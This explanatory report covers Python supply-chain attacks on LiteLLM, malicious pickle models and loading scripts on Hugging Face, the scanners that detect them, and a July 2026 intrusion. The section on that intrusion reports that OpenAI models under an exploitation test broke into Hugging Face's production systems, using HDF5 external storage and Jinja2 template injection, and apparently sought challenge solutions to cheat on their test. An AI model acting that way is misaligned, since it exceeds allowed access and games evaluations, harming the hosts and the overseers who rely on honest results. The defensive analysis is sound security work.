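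*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, which, as in March, is not the number of victims. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz recognised this as a known crime in which thieves run models on other people's accounts and leave the owners with the bill. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

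### What the October signature proved

LiteLLM had made its release process much stricter after the March compromise. It moved testing, security scans and publishing into separate environments and announced the new pipeline on March 30. It also adopted Trusted Publishers, a system in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named build process with short-lived credentials, so a thief has very little time to use a stolen one.

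Trusted Publishers can also provide an attestation, a signed statement of which build process published a file. If LiteLLM had already been using attestations in March, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 would have lacked them, because the attackers uploaded both with a stolen token. Anyone who checked would have had reason to be suspicious.

LiteLLM also began signing its container images with Cosign. A signature lets users check that an image came from whoever controls the signing key and has not changed since it was signed.

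These measures did not help in October because, as LiteLLM acknowledges, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release. The valid signature proved that the official pipeline had produced the files and that nobody had altered them afterwards, but it could not prove that the pipeline had used LiteLLM's real source code or that the people whose tokens approved the release knew about it.

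LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23 and stopped using a stored key in November. The signing system now issues a short-lived certificate for the identity of the build process, so there is no stored key for an attacker to steal. According to Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), users of a December 4 version can check that the certificate names the official release workflow. The October images would probably have passed this check too, because the attacker changed where the workflow got its code, which would not have changed its name.

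A better check would compare the exact source repository and commit with the expected ones. This would have detected the extra hyphen in October. However, the record of the source would have to come from a part of the build system that the attacker could not edit, and an attacker with an organisation owner's token can edit a great deal.

During the October response, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account and began cancelling every token connected to its systems. On November 2, it announced changes to its release schedule. Trail of Bits, which publishes the machine-learning rules for Semgrep, has since reviewed LiteLLM's code for other flaws.

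### Which defences would have worked

| Defence | March: 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | October: 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching versions to advisories | Too late to prevent the first installations | Too late to prevent the first installations |
| Pinning with hashes | Effective | Effective, if it covers container images |
| Waiting three days | Effective | Effective, if it covers container images |
| Comparing the package with its source | Could find that 1.82.8 had no release on GitHub | Could find the added files, among harmless differences |
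| Signatures and proof of build origin | Not yet in use, but could have exposed the direct upload | Ineffective, because the official pipeline signed the release |
| Behavioural analysis of new packages | Could flag the startup file in 1.82.8 | Could flag the startup files, but some users installed the release first |

**Pinning.** Pinning an exact version number would have been enough protection in both cases, even without a hash, because the attackers published under new numbers. PyPI warns that `pip freeze` does not produce a full lock file because it omits hashes, and suggests tools such as `uv lock` or `pip-compile` with hashes turned on. For container images, the equivalent is to request an image by its digest, a hash of its contents, instead of by a tag such as `latest`. After March, LiteLLM had made tags on Docker Hub unchangeable, but this protects only existing versions, not users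 who request the newest one.

A pinned version can still contain accidental flaws. In March, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer release. In April, it announced a flaw in how the gateway checks keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A company that pinned 1.82.6 in March and never upgraded was safe from the malware but exposed to that flaw.

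**Waiting.** PyPI recommends that installers ignore very recent releases, and gives this setting for pip 26.1 and later:

```ini
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

`P3D` means three days. PyPI blocked both LiteLLM attacks within three hours, so a one-day delay would have been enough. The same setting would also have blocked the malicious releases when LiteLLM was installed as a dependency of another package. It does not apply to container images, which need their own rule. GitHub's Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default.

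Waiting to install new releases is likely to remain useful even if many more people do it, because security companies can examine new packages without relying on users. One such company was the first to report the October attack, and PyPI also works with researchers who regularly scan its packages. But FutureSearch discovered the March attack because an engineer's machine crashed, and if every user had waited three days, that crash would also have come three days later. Quieter malware could also go undetected for longer than the delay.

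Comparing a package with its source code is a practical check for a popular library. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 of its earlier PyPI releases with the matching code on GitHub and found no concerning differences. In October, the package for version 1.107.0 contained malware but the official GitHub tag did not, so the two did not match.

The mismatch was harder to spot than it sounds. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the source-code version of the package with the repository. The source-code version most closely matched a commit later than the tagged one, with five files edited. Four edits were harmless and also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth added one line, which told the build tool to include an extra folder. That folder was missing from the source-code version and appeared only in the wheels,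 the ready-to-install files that most people download.

A rule requiring an exact match would have raised false alarms about genuine releases, while a scanner that read only the source-code version would have found only one odd line. The scanner needs to open the wheels, ignore the changes that a normal build makes and report any additional files. It would have found three such files in October. The comparison may become harder as LiteLLM moves its code to Rust, because users receive Rust programs as machine code, which is difficult to compare with the text on GitHub.

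**Behavioural analysis.** A scanner can examine what a new release would do, or install it on an isolated machine and record what it does. A release that adds a startup file, reads passwords and contacts an unfamiliar address deserves attention, even if no advisory exists. A startup file alone is weak evidence because legitimate packages also use them. Version 1.82.7 didn't have one, so a scanner would have had to examine the gateway's code or run the gateway.

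Security firms analysed the October release quickly. Socket published *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) at 13:41 UTC, about two hours after the release and 18 minutes after PyPI had blocked it. To catch the malicious code in time, a company installing the package at noon would have needed a scanner that inspected it before installation.

PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, which can trigger an automatic quarantine. This happened with Telnyx, a library for telephone services that the attackers also compromised in March. It was still available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, so automatic quarantine does not guarantee a quick response. Such a delay matters less for most malware, because it comes in new packages that few people use. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and also has to find harmful changes to popular libraries among ordinary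 updates.

If a team can adopt only two of these defences, a full lock file and a short delay before changing it are the best choice. They would have prevented infection through PyPI in both attacks, and they do not require the team to recognise malware.

### Finding affected machines afterwards

Advisories are most useful after such an attack, when a company needs to know where it installed the release. The dependency graph can identify the notebooks and services that depend on LiteLLM, but a list of current versions can miss past installations. A build machine may have installed 1.82.8 at 11:00, sent its passwords to the attackers and been deleted when the build finished. Another may have upgraded to a clean version the next day. LiteLLM therefore published user-contributed scripts that search old build logs for the two March versions.

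Searching an infected machine can run the malware again, because the usual command, `pip show litellm`, starts Python. A scanner written in Python does the same if it runs in the affected environment. KIberblick recommends searching the folder of installed libraries without starting Python. Rebuilding the environment is safer than deleting the malicious files one by one, particularly since the October malware also installed a program that could download more code.

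Neither step recovers a stolen password. LiteLLM advises anyone who ran the October release on a machine with internet access to assume the theft succeeded and replace every key the machine could reach. For a gateway, this includes every model provider key in its database. Someone was testing stolen credentials within hours, so replacing them should come before a long investigation.

### Should a scanner have powerful credentials?

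Trivy needed to read LiteLLM's files and compare them with advisories. It did not need permission to publish LiteLLM, but it had access to that permission because the build put everything in one place. The agent platform also had more access than it needed. Its job was to propose code changes, but its token could change any repository and turn off the rules protecting that repository.

Scanners are especially tempting to attackers because companies run them automatically on their most important code. Companies may also trust a scanner more than other software because it is a security tool. The simplest precaution is to run the scanner on a copy of the code, in an environment that contains no secrets and is deleted afterwards. If Trivy had run this way, the malicious version could still have copied LiteLLM's source code, which was already public.

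Some scanners do need credentials. TruffleHog tests the keys it finds on the services they belong to, and a tool that checks private packages must be able to download them. The company can give such a scanner its own read-only account and credentials that expire when the scan ends. It can also restrict the scanner's internet access to the addresses it needs, which would make it harder to send stolen data elsewhere.

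The scanner needs to be pinned too. TeamPCP moved existing tags, so a project that specified an older version of trivy-action by its tag could still have received malicious code. A commit hash would have prevented this because it always refers to the same code. LiteLLM has pinned the GitHub components in its build and added zizmor, a tool that checks build instructions for unpinned dependencies and leaked credentials. A pinned scanner can still give up-to-date results if it can download new advisories.

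## Scanning a public hub for hidden code: the MalHug study of Hugging Face

The LiteLLM attackers had to steal credentials to publish under a trusted name, but anyone with an account can upload a model or dataset to the Hugging Face Hub. Some of these uploads run code on the computers of people who load them. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched most of the Hub for malicious uploads with a scanner they called MalHug.

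### How loading a download can run code

Dataset authors wrote loading scripts when the library could not read their data's format. Suppose the complaints dataset had consisted of scanned letters and a script, `complaints.py`, to turn them into records. When the engineer called `load_dataset`, the library would have downloaded and run the script. The line `print("Thank you for using my dataset")` would have displayed its message on the engineer's screen, and any other Python in the script would also have run with the engineer's permissions. In mid-2024, at the time of the MalHug study, the library ran these scripts by default, and users did not yet have to pass `trust_remote_code=True`.

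A pickle file is less obviously a program. When Python pickles an object, it writes a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and loading the file carries them out in order. For text and plain numbers, the instructions only put the values back. For other objects, they name a Python function and call it. Without a few bookkeeping steps, the pickle file for the complex number 3 + 4i contains these instructions:

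```text
SHORT_BINUNICODE  'builtins'
SHORT_BINUNICODE  'complex'
STACK_GLOBAL                   find the function named complex
BINFLOAT          3.0
BINFLOAT          4.0
TUPLE2                         group the two numbers
REDUCE                         call complex(3.0, 4.0)
STOP                           return the result
```

Calling `complex` is harmless, but whoever makes the file chooses the function. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file can only name functions that are already on the machine. This is little protection, because Python comes with functions that run any text as code. A defender can use Python's standard `pickletools` module to print the file's instructions without running them.

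PyTorch usually saves a model as a zip archive with a pickle file inside. More than 55% of the models in the MalHug study used pickle or a closely related format.

### How MalHug searches

The researchers, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese financial company Ant Group, ran MalHug for over three months on Ant Group's internal copy of the Hub. Leaving out repositories with restricted access, they covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, or 179.4 terabytes of data. MalHug works in five steps:

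1. It extracts the loading script from each dataset that has one and searches it for risky functions, such as those that run system commands or contact a server. Only 6,578 datasets, or 3.7%, had a script.
2. It decodes model files without loading them. For a PyTorch model, it unpacks the archive, lists the pickle instructions and looks for six that can import or call something. If it finds any, it uses Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, to translate the file into a readable structure, and then extracts any suspicious code. It also recovers the source code of Lambda layers, which are custom Python functions inside models made with the Keras library.
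3. It follows data through the extracted code, a method called taint analysis.
4. It compares the code with patterns for things that function names do not reveal, such as malicious system commands stored as text. For this it uses YARA, a pattern-matching tool popular with malware researchers.
5. It sorts the suspicious code by what it does, and people review the results.

Taint analysis is useful because harmless code often contains risky functions. A loading script might read the computer's settings to find the user's home folder, then download scanned letters from a website. A scanner that only looked for functions that read settings or contact a server would find both. Taint analysis marks the value that came from the settings, follows it from variable to variable, and raises an alarm only if it reaches a dangerous call, such as one that sends it to the server. To find remote-control attacks,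 the researchers instead marked suspicious commands and checked whether they reached a function that executes them.

The search for risky functions produced 4,639 matches, 91% of them for `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use `getattr` to reach a dangerous function, but the researchers examined how these files used it and found no malicious case, which left 408 other matches.

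### What the 100 finds mean

MalHug identified 91 malicious models and nine malicious loading scripts. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. One loading script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, and another sent details of the computer and its running programs to an outside server. Experienced researchers reviewed the code by hand and recognized some of the finds as proofs of concept, which security researchers had uploaded to demonstrate an attack and which did no direct harm.

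The rates depend heavily on what the finds are divided by:

| Finds | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 91 models | 705,991 models | 1 in 7,758 |
| 91 models | 572,933 models, without empty repositories | 1 in 6,296 |
| 9 loading scripts | 176,386 datasets | 1 in 19,598 |
| 9 loading scripts | 6,578 datasets with a script | 1 in 731 |

The last row is a better measure of the risk from loading scripts, because a dataset without a loading script cannot contain a malicious one. For someone who loaded only datasets with scripts, the risk was much higher than the rate for all datasets suggests.

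These figures count uploads rather than victims, so they don't measure the rate of attack. The harm from a malicious model depends on how many people load it, and a single popular one could harm thousands. The counts also include the proofs of concept. One account uploaded ten of the 91 models, and its owner had labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but they still gave an outside server control of any machine that loaded them.

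The true number of malicious uploads may be higher. The researchers had no set of known malicious uploads to measure recall against, and they acknowledge that their list of risky functions may be incomplete. They also could not examine about 55,000 models with restricted access, or anything no longer on the Hub.

Most of the malicious uploads found dated from late in the study period, with the highest shares in the first two quarters of 2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attacks were becoming more frequent or sophisticated. But the Hub was also growing, and older malicious uploads had had more time to be found and deleted, so a count made in mid-2024 could show a rise even if attackers had been equally active throughout.

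### Lists of forbidden and permitted calls

Zhao and colleagues compare MalHug's features with those of Fickling and Protect AI's ModelScan, but they did not run the three tools on the same files to see which caught more. Fickling reads only pickle files, while ModelScan also reads Keras and TensorFlow models. Both look for risky functions without tracing how data flows through the code, and neither reads loading scripts. MalHug relies on Fickling and ModelScan to pick out suspicious models, so a malicious file they miss might never reach its taint analysis.

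ModelScan has a list of forbidden calls and flags any file that uses one. This lets unusual but harmless models through, but also any dangerous function missing from the list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete list is impossible because it would have to cover almost every Python library. Researchers have repeatedly found gaps in pickle scanners.

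A scanner can instead use a list of permitted calls and flag everything else. Trail of Bits built such a list for Fickling from 3,000 pickle files in the most downloaded repositories. A function qualifies only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of other objects, import anything else or load another serialized file. In Trail of Bits' own test, Fickling flagged every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories, like those used to build the list, so the tool may do worse on unusual models.

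The choice of list matters greatly. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DITTO* that Fickling flagged 99.6% of harmless files when it used its default list, which permits a few basic Python functions but not the machine-learning libraries that most models need.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch's own loader has by default allowed only calls on a permitted list. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, checked 1,426 popular repositories whose models were available only as pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader blocks. Some libraries turn the protection off so that their models will load. The text-analysis library flair does this, and its users may not realise it. Kellas and colleagues propose a separate list for each library, which their tool, PickleBall, generates from the library's source code.

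Both kinds of list classify functions by name, so neither can handle `getattr` well. Forbidding it flags many harmless models, but attackers can exploit it if it is permitted. Qin and colleagues examined 21 files that the Hub had labelled unsafe in popular repositories and found them all harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used `getattr`. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) report in *SafePickle* that about 98% of the Hub's "unsafe" labels are wrong.

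The alternative is to check what a file does with the function. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, simulates the loading process without making any risky calls. It then uses a language model to assess whether the relevant steps look like a normal way to rebuild a model.

Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested ModelScan on 135 groups of artificial files, 70 of them malicious. Every verdict ModelScan reached was correct, but it reached one for only 67 groups. A company that treated an unfinished scan as a pass would have let in 48 malicious groups. The table compares this result with the others:

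| Approach | Tool | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged or blocked | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls | ModelScan | 22 of 70 groups, 48 unfinished | 0 of 65 groups, 20 unfinished | Lan and colleagues |
| Permitted calls, one list | Fickling with its machine-learning list | 100% | 1% | Trail of Bits |
| Permitted calls, a list for each library | PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 | Kellas and colleagues |
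| How the file uses each call | DITTO | 92 of 92 | 0.7% of 959 | Qin and colleagues |

The tests used different files, and only the first was independent of the tool's makers, so the table's results cannot be used to rank the tools. Even DITTO's low false-alarm rate would be a burden on a large hub. If one model in 7,758 is malicious, as in MalHug's count, a scanner that wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless models raises about 54 false alarms for each malicious model it catches.

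A permitted list is the better default for a company that uses a few common kinds of model, because checking the occasional blocked file takes someone an hour. A public hub has to accept almost everything, so it benefits more from scanners that examine how a file uses each function.

### The end of loading scripts and the decline of pickle

While its Datasets library still supported scripts, Hugging Face turned off the online preview for datasets that contained a script because "some people were abusing it", according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. Hugging Face removed script support from the library in version 4.0.0, in July 2025.

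This closed the route that the nine malicious scripts had used, but it also broke legitimate datasets. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a well-known test for AI assistants, would no longer load. Someone replied that nobody had had time to convert it yet. The library shows users an error message with instructions to ask the dataset's author for a standard format such as Parquet, which stores tables of data without loading code.

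For users who can't wait, one user in the thread *Cannot load Conll2003* suggested loading a converted copy from another account or going back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. The converted copy is safer, but the user has to trust whoever made it. The old version can also run other datasets' scripts, so a version scanner could flag anything below 4.0.0. Datasets without scripts can be dangerous too, and in July 2026 an intruder used one to get into Hugging Face itself.

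Pickle is disappearing more slowly. Its main replacement, safetensors, stores only the model's numbers and a short description of them, so loading a file doesn't call functions chosen by the file's author. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The real drop is probably smaller, because the earlier figure includes old repositories, many of which keep a pickle copy beside the safetensors one.

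Across all uploads, however, pickle files outnumber safetensors files. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to the Hub in two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. Some of these pickle files are by-products, such as the one in which the Transformers library automatically saves a model's training settings. That file isn't needed to use the model, but loading it carries the same risk as loading any other pickle file.

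### What the Hub scans today

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time its owner commits a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. The scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Cisco supplies an updated version with custom detection rules that covers every public file on the Hub, including datasets.

A second scan lists the functions that each pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones on the file's page. Hugging Face warns that this scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

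Two commercial scanners focus on models. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes Protect AI's Guardian, which looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats. JFrog's scanner examines any code it finds in a model file, because such code is often harmless. A dataset therefore depends mainly on the antivirus scan, the pickle scan if it contains pickle files, and the search for passwords and keys. Hugging Face lists no scanner for a dataset's settings, such as the YAML block in its card.

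A file on the Hub may have no badge because it is waiting for a scan, which can take a few minutes, or because the scan failed. A missing badge therefore does not mean that the file passed. In Qin and colleagues' sample, 685 of 9,544 pickle files, or 7%, had no valid result. Another 2,998 were labeled "caution", which leaves the user to decide whether the file is safe.

The engineer may never see these labels. Protect AI pointed out in 2024 that the warnings appeared on the website but not when a program loaded a flagged model or dataset. The complaints notebook downloads its model and dataset without anyone visiting the site. A company can address this by having staff load models from an internal copy of the Hub that contains only files that have been fully scanned and found clean.

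### Custom model code on five platforms

Safetensors does not solve the problem of models that need their own Python code. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how common such models are on five model-sharing platforms. They looked for a tag that marks custom code and for the file names that loading libraries expect. They also checked each platform's documentation for automatic security scans, as of October 2025.

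| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Automatic security scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | Yes |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | None documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | None documented, but maintainers review contributions |

The percentages are small, but together they represent about 46,000 repositories. None of the five platforms fully isolates custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

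The researchers then checked the code itself. They built a call graph to find which files could run while a model loads, which reduced 128,487 Python files to 67,009. On Hugging Face, each of four tools flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, but few of the findings suggest malware:

- Bandit flagged 7.7%. About 78% of its findings were `assert` statements, the same mostly harmless habit that dominated the Stack Overflow study.
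- YARA flagged 7.0%. About 83% of its matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format, which is probably a coincidence in Python code. Most of the rest of its common matches were for code that checks whether it is running on a virtual machine. Malware sometimes does this to avoid analysis, but so do ordinary programs.
- CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, flagged 5.2%. More than 98% of its alerts warned that an attacker could guess a secret by timing how long a comparison takes. Language-model code is full of variables named "token", meaning a piece of text, and CodeQL may have mistaken some of them for secret access tokens.
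- Semgrep flagged 4.6%, mostly for unsafe deserialization and for running text as code. These are more serious weaknesses, because an attacker who controls the input could exploit them, but their presence does not mean the author intended any harm.

The researchers also tried ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, none of which found anything in the code that runs during loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these tools mainly inspect stored model files. A repository's weights can therefore pass a scan when the Python files beside them haven't been properly checked.

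Siddiq and colleagues read 612 forum posts, bug reports and proposed code changes about `trust_remote_code` and PyTorch Hub's equivalent, `trust_repo`. Some developers feared malicious code or worked under rules that forbade the setting. Others had practical complaints, such as models that failed to load or hosting services that did not support custom code. Many wanted the maintainers of the official libraries to adopt the models' custom code so that developers would not need the setting.

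Some developers mistakenly thought the setting only let the library read a model's description, or confused it with naming an exact revision, which is a separate precaution. The researchers found the posts by searching for the names of the settings, so the sample leaves out developers who turned them on without trouble and never wrote about it.

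## A dataset that opened a way into its host: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The malicious uploads in the MalHug study threatened people who downloaded them, but Hugging Face's own servers also open uploaded datasets. They read the files automatically so that visitors can preview and search the records. In July 2026, a set of OpenAI models used this service to break into Hugging Face's production systems, which run the live site, without anyone having to download anything. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to exploit software flaws.

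Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, complains that most coverage focused on the AI and hardly examined how it got in through the datasets. Hugging Face's own account of the entry also changed. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes two ways of running code on a server, a "remote-code dataset loader" and a template in a dataset's configuration. Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on July 27. The summary of that report, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, replaces the remote-code loader with a feature of the HDF5 file format that ran no code. Neither the HDF5 feature nor the template needed a dataset loading script, but someone who had read only the first notice might have concluded that banning such scripts, as Hugging Face had done in its library a year earlier,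 would stop this kind of attack.

### How a valid file returned the server's own secrets

HDF5 is a format for large arrays of numbers, and scientists use it widely. One file can hold many arrays, each with a description of its shape, the type of its numbers and the place where its bytes are. (HDF5's own documentation calls each array a "dataset", which is a different use of the word from a dataset on the Hub.)

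The bytes are normally in the same file as the description. With a feature called external raw storage, the description names other files instead, and the HDF5 library reads the bytes from those. A laboratory could use this to describe a very large instrument recording without copying it. According to The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*, the feature has existed since HDF5 1.0.0, released in November 1998.

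The intruder used it as follows:

1. The intruder uploaded valid HDF5 files in which the description of an array named a file on whichever computer opened it.
2. A Hugging Face worker, one of the processes that prepare datasets for the site, opened the upload.
3. The HDF5 library read the named file with the worker's permissions and returned its bytes as if they were the array.
4. The worker treated the bytes as ordinary data, and the intruder collected them through Hugging Face's API, the interface through which programs request data from the site.

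One of the files was where Linux exposes a running program's environment settings, and the worker's settings contained secrets such as access tokens. The intruder also obtained the worker's source code, which showed how the service handled datasets and may have helped them find the second entry point.

If the engineer opened such a file in the complaints notebook, the library would read the engineer's own settings, but the result would stay on the laptop. The feature leaks data only when the person who supplied the file can also see the output, as on any site that previews uploads. Security specialists call the program in such a case a confused deputy, because an outsider gets it to use permissions that the outsider lacks.

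Hugging Face's dataset loader kept a list of permitted web addresses to limit where a dataset could make the worker fetch files from. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that this list covered only remote addresses. Both entry points made the worker act on itself, so the list did not apply to them.

### How a configuration field came to run code

The second entry point was in a dataset's configuration. A large dataset may be spread across many files, and fsspec, a Python library for reading from different kinds of storage, can use an index to find the pieces. Each entry in the index gives a file, an offset (the byte at which the piece starts) and a length. When the pieces are evenly spaced, one entry can describe them all with a template, which is text with blanks for a program to fill in. A harmless one might look like this:

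```json
{
  "key": "record_{{ i }}",
  "url": "complaints.bin",
  "offset": "{{ i * 1000 }}",
  "length": "1000",
  "dimensions": { "i": { "stop": 40 } }
}
```

This describes 40 records of 1,000 bytes each. Jinja2, a common Python template engine, replaces `i` with each number from 0 to 39 and works out the offsets, so the third record starts at byte 2,000.

Jinja2 evaluates `i * 1000` as an expression, and its expressions can look up parts of Python objects as well as do arithmetic. A chain of lookups that starts from a harmless object can end at a function that runs any code. (`getattr` creates a similar problem for pickle scanners.) According to ZenML, the intruder put such an expression in the offset field, and the worker evaluated it while preparing the dataset.

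This is template injection. A program can use templates safely if its developers write them and outsiders supply only the values that fill the blanks, but here the intruder supplied the template itself. According to the security company Elastic, the HDF5 read first disclosed secrets and source code, and the template then let the intruder run commands. The commands ran with the worker's permissions, so the intruder could now use the worker's network connections as well as read its files.

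### What the intruder took

The first notice reported that the intruder had taken cloud credentials and several other credentials that Hugging Face's services used. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds a key for signing identity tokens and a credential with write access to the company's internal source code. The intruder was inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, until the company cut off access on July 13.

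The intruder accessed only five datasets of customer content. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes a version of the timeline that describes them as containing solutions to the hacking challenges the models were attempting. In the version that Schneier quotes, the connection is a more cautious inference from the datasets' names and files. Either way, the models were apparently trying to cheat on their test.

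Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the number five is easy to misread because it counts only customer content, not everything the intruder reached. The intruder also read an internal database behind the dataset service. Its customer records were technical details of searches, and noze reports that network logs rule out a bulk copy.

Hugging Face found no changes to public models, datasets or hosted applications. The stolen credential gave write access to the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes, and the published packages and container images still matched their expected hashes. These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation, and noze notes that there is no independent forensic report. The hash comparison is the strongest evidence, because a user who had recorded a hash before July could repeat it.

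The intruder had compressed and scrambled the stolen data, so searching the logs for readable keys found only about a quarter of the leaked secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after recovering the scrambling key, which had also leaked into the logs. Replacing only the keys that a secret scanner could recognise would have left most of the exposed ones working. Hugging Face replaced credentials even for systems that the intruder had not directly accessed, and advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

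### Was this a flaw in HDF5?

Some accounts blamed the file format, and a talk at Black Hat, a large security conference, called the problem "the HDF5 vulnerability". The HDF Group, which maintains the format, rejects that description. Its executive director, Heber (2026), points out that the intruder's files were valid and that the HDF5 library worked as documented and ran none of the intruder's code.

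The group's main argument is that the HDF5 library has no permissions of its own and can read only what the program using it can read. Hugging Face gave its worker access to secrets, let strangers choose what the worker opened, and sent the contents back to them. Calling this a flaw in HDF5 might also lead defenders to update the library and consider the matter closed, though the update would not fix the problem. Hugging Face fixed it by changing how its dataset-processing software handles external references.

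For services that accept files from strangers, the group recommends these precautions:

- Reject external raw storage unless the service needs it, and otherwise allow only approved folders.
- List a file's external references without following them.
- Run the program that reads the files with as little access to the disk as possible, and keep credentials and sensitive source code away from it.
- Apply the same rules to external links, which point to objects in other HDF5 files, to virtual datasets, which assemble one array from several files, and to plugins, which are extra code that the library loads when it needs it.

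This is sound advice, but it works only if each developer knows the feature exists. A programmer who wants to preview an HDF5 file calls a function that opens it, and nothing in that call indicates that the file may specify other files to read. The argument for turning the feature off by default is that developers should be protected even if they don't know about it.

The group's own audit supports that case. In September 2026, The HDF Group (2026) rated the problem in the dataset service as critical and the same kind of problem in Keras, the machine-learning library, as high. Affected versions of Keras can disclose local files because they follow external references when they load a model. If separate teams of experienced developers make the same mistake, the default is probably part of the cause. NumPy and PyTorch have already tightened their defaults for pickle files for similar reasons.

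A change could stop existing users' programs from reading their data after years of working. Some of the scientific files saved in HDF5 over nearly three decades may depend on external storage, and the library has no way to check whether a file came from a colleague or a stranger.

Heber writes that "working as designed" does not resolve the issue, even though the behaviour is documented. The HDF Group is developing a profile for untrusted files that would deny access to outside files by default, and in *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* it asks developers which of these features they use. Both sides therefore want a safe mode, but it is still undecided who has to request it. If services must select the profile, those whose developers don't know about external storage will keep the old behaviour.

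Refusing by default for everyone seems better. A scientist whose file no longer opens sees an error and can look up the setting, while a service may leak its passwords without any sign of trouble. But the HDF Group's diagnosis is right, because even a safe HDF5 library would have left the template injection open on a worker that still held secrets.

### What each check would have seen

| Check | HDF5 file that names a file outside itself | Template in the offset field |
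|---|---|---|
| Malware scanner | A valid data file with no code in it | Probably nothing, because the intruder had compressed and encoded the commands |
| Version scanner | No flawed version of HDF5 to report | Nothing, without an advisory for Hugging Face's own service |
| Format-aware scanner for HDF5 | The external reference and the path it names | Nothing, because the template was outside the HDF5 file |
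| Schema check on the configuration | Nothing, if the path was only inside the HDF5 file | Text in a field that should contain a number |

The HDF5 files contained only numbers, descriptions and a path, so ClamAV, the Hub's antivirus scanner, had no malware to detect in them. A scanner could have a signature for suspicious templates, but someone would first have to consider that a dataset's configuration might contain code.

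Version scanners can help when the fault is in a library that many people install. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), published on July 24, describes a separate flaw in Hugging Face's Datasets library, up to version 5.0.0, that let a dataset's metadata name files outside the dataset's own folder. The engineer could find this flaw by checking the installed version, but no outsider could have checked the version of the service that Hugging Face ran on its own servers.

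A format-aware scanner understands the structure of a particular kind of file. For HDF5, it can read the description of each array and stop before it reads any data. The security firm SecureLayer7 recommends checking a property called `external` in h5py, the usual Python library for HDF5. A basic version takes a few lines:

```python
import h5py

def arrays_stored_elsewhere(path):
    found = []

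    def check(name, item):
        if isinstance(item, h5py.Dataset) and item.external:
            found.append(name)

    with h5py.File(path, "r") as f:
        f.visititems(check)
    return found
```

The function returns the names of all arrays whose bytes are in other files, so the service can refuse the upload. False alarms should be rare on a public hub, because a path on the author's own disk would not work for anyone who downloaded the dataset. A reference to another file in the same repository might be legitimate.

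This function does not look for external links or virtual datasets, so a complete scanner would need rules for those too. Opening the file to scan it also carries some risk. The September audit reports that malformed descriptions could trigger memory errors in some older releases of the HDF5 library, and that some versions of Keras run code embedded in old-style HDF5 models even with Keras's safe mode on. Summarizing the audit, the HDF Group's *HDF5 beyond the file* warns that "HDF5 input is not necessarily inert data". A service should therefore isolate the scanner as carefully as the worker.

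A schema check compares a configuration with a list of permitted fields and the type of value allowed in each. A rule that the offset must be a whole number of zero or more would have rejected the intruder's template without checking for Jinja2 syntax or signs of an attack. It would also reject the harmless example above, so the author would have to write out all 40 offsets, which a short script can do. The check must run before the template engine, because the engine runs any code in the template.

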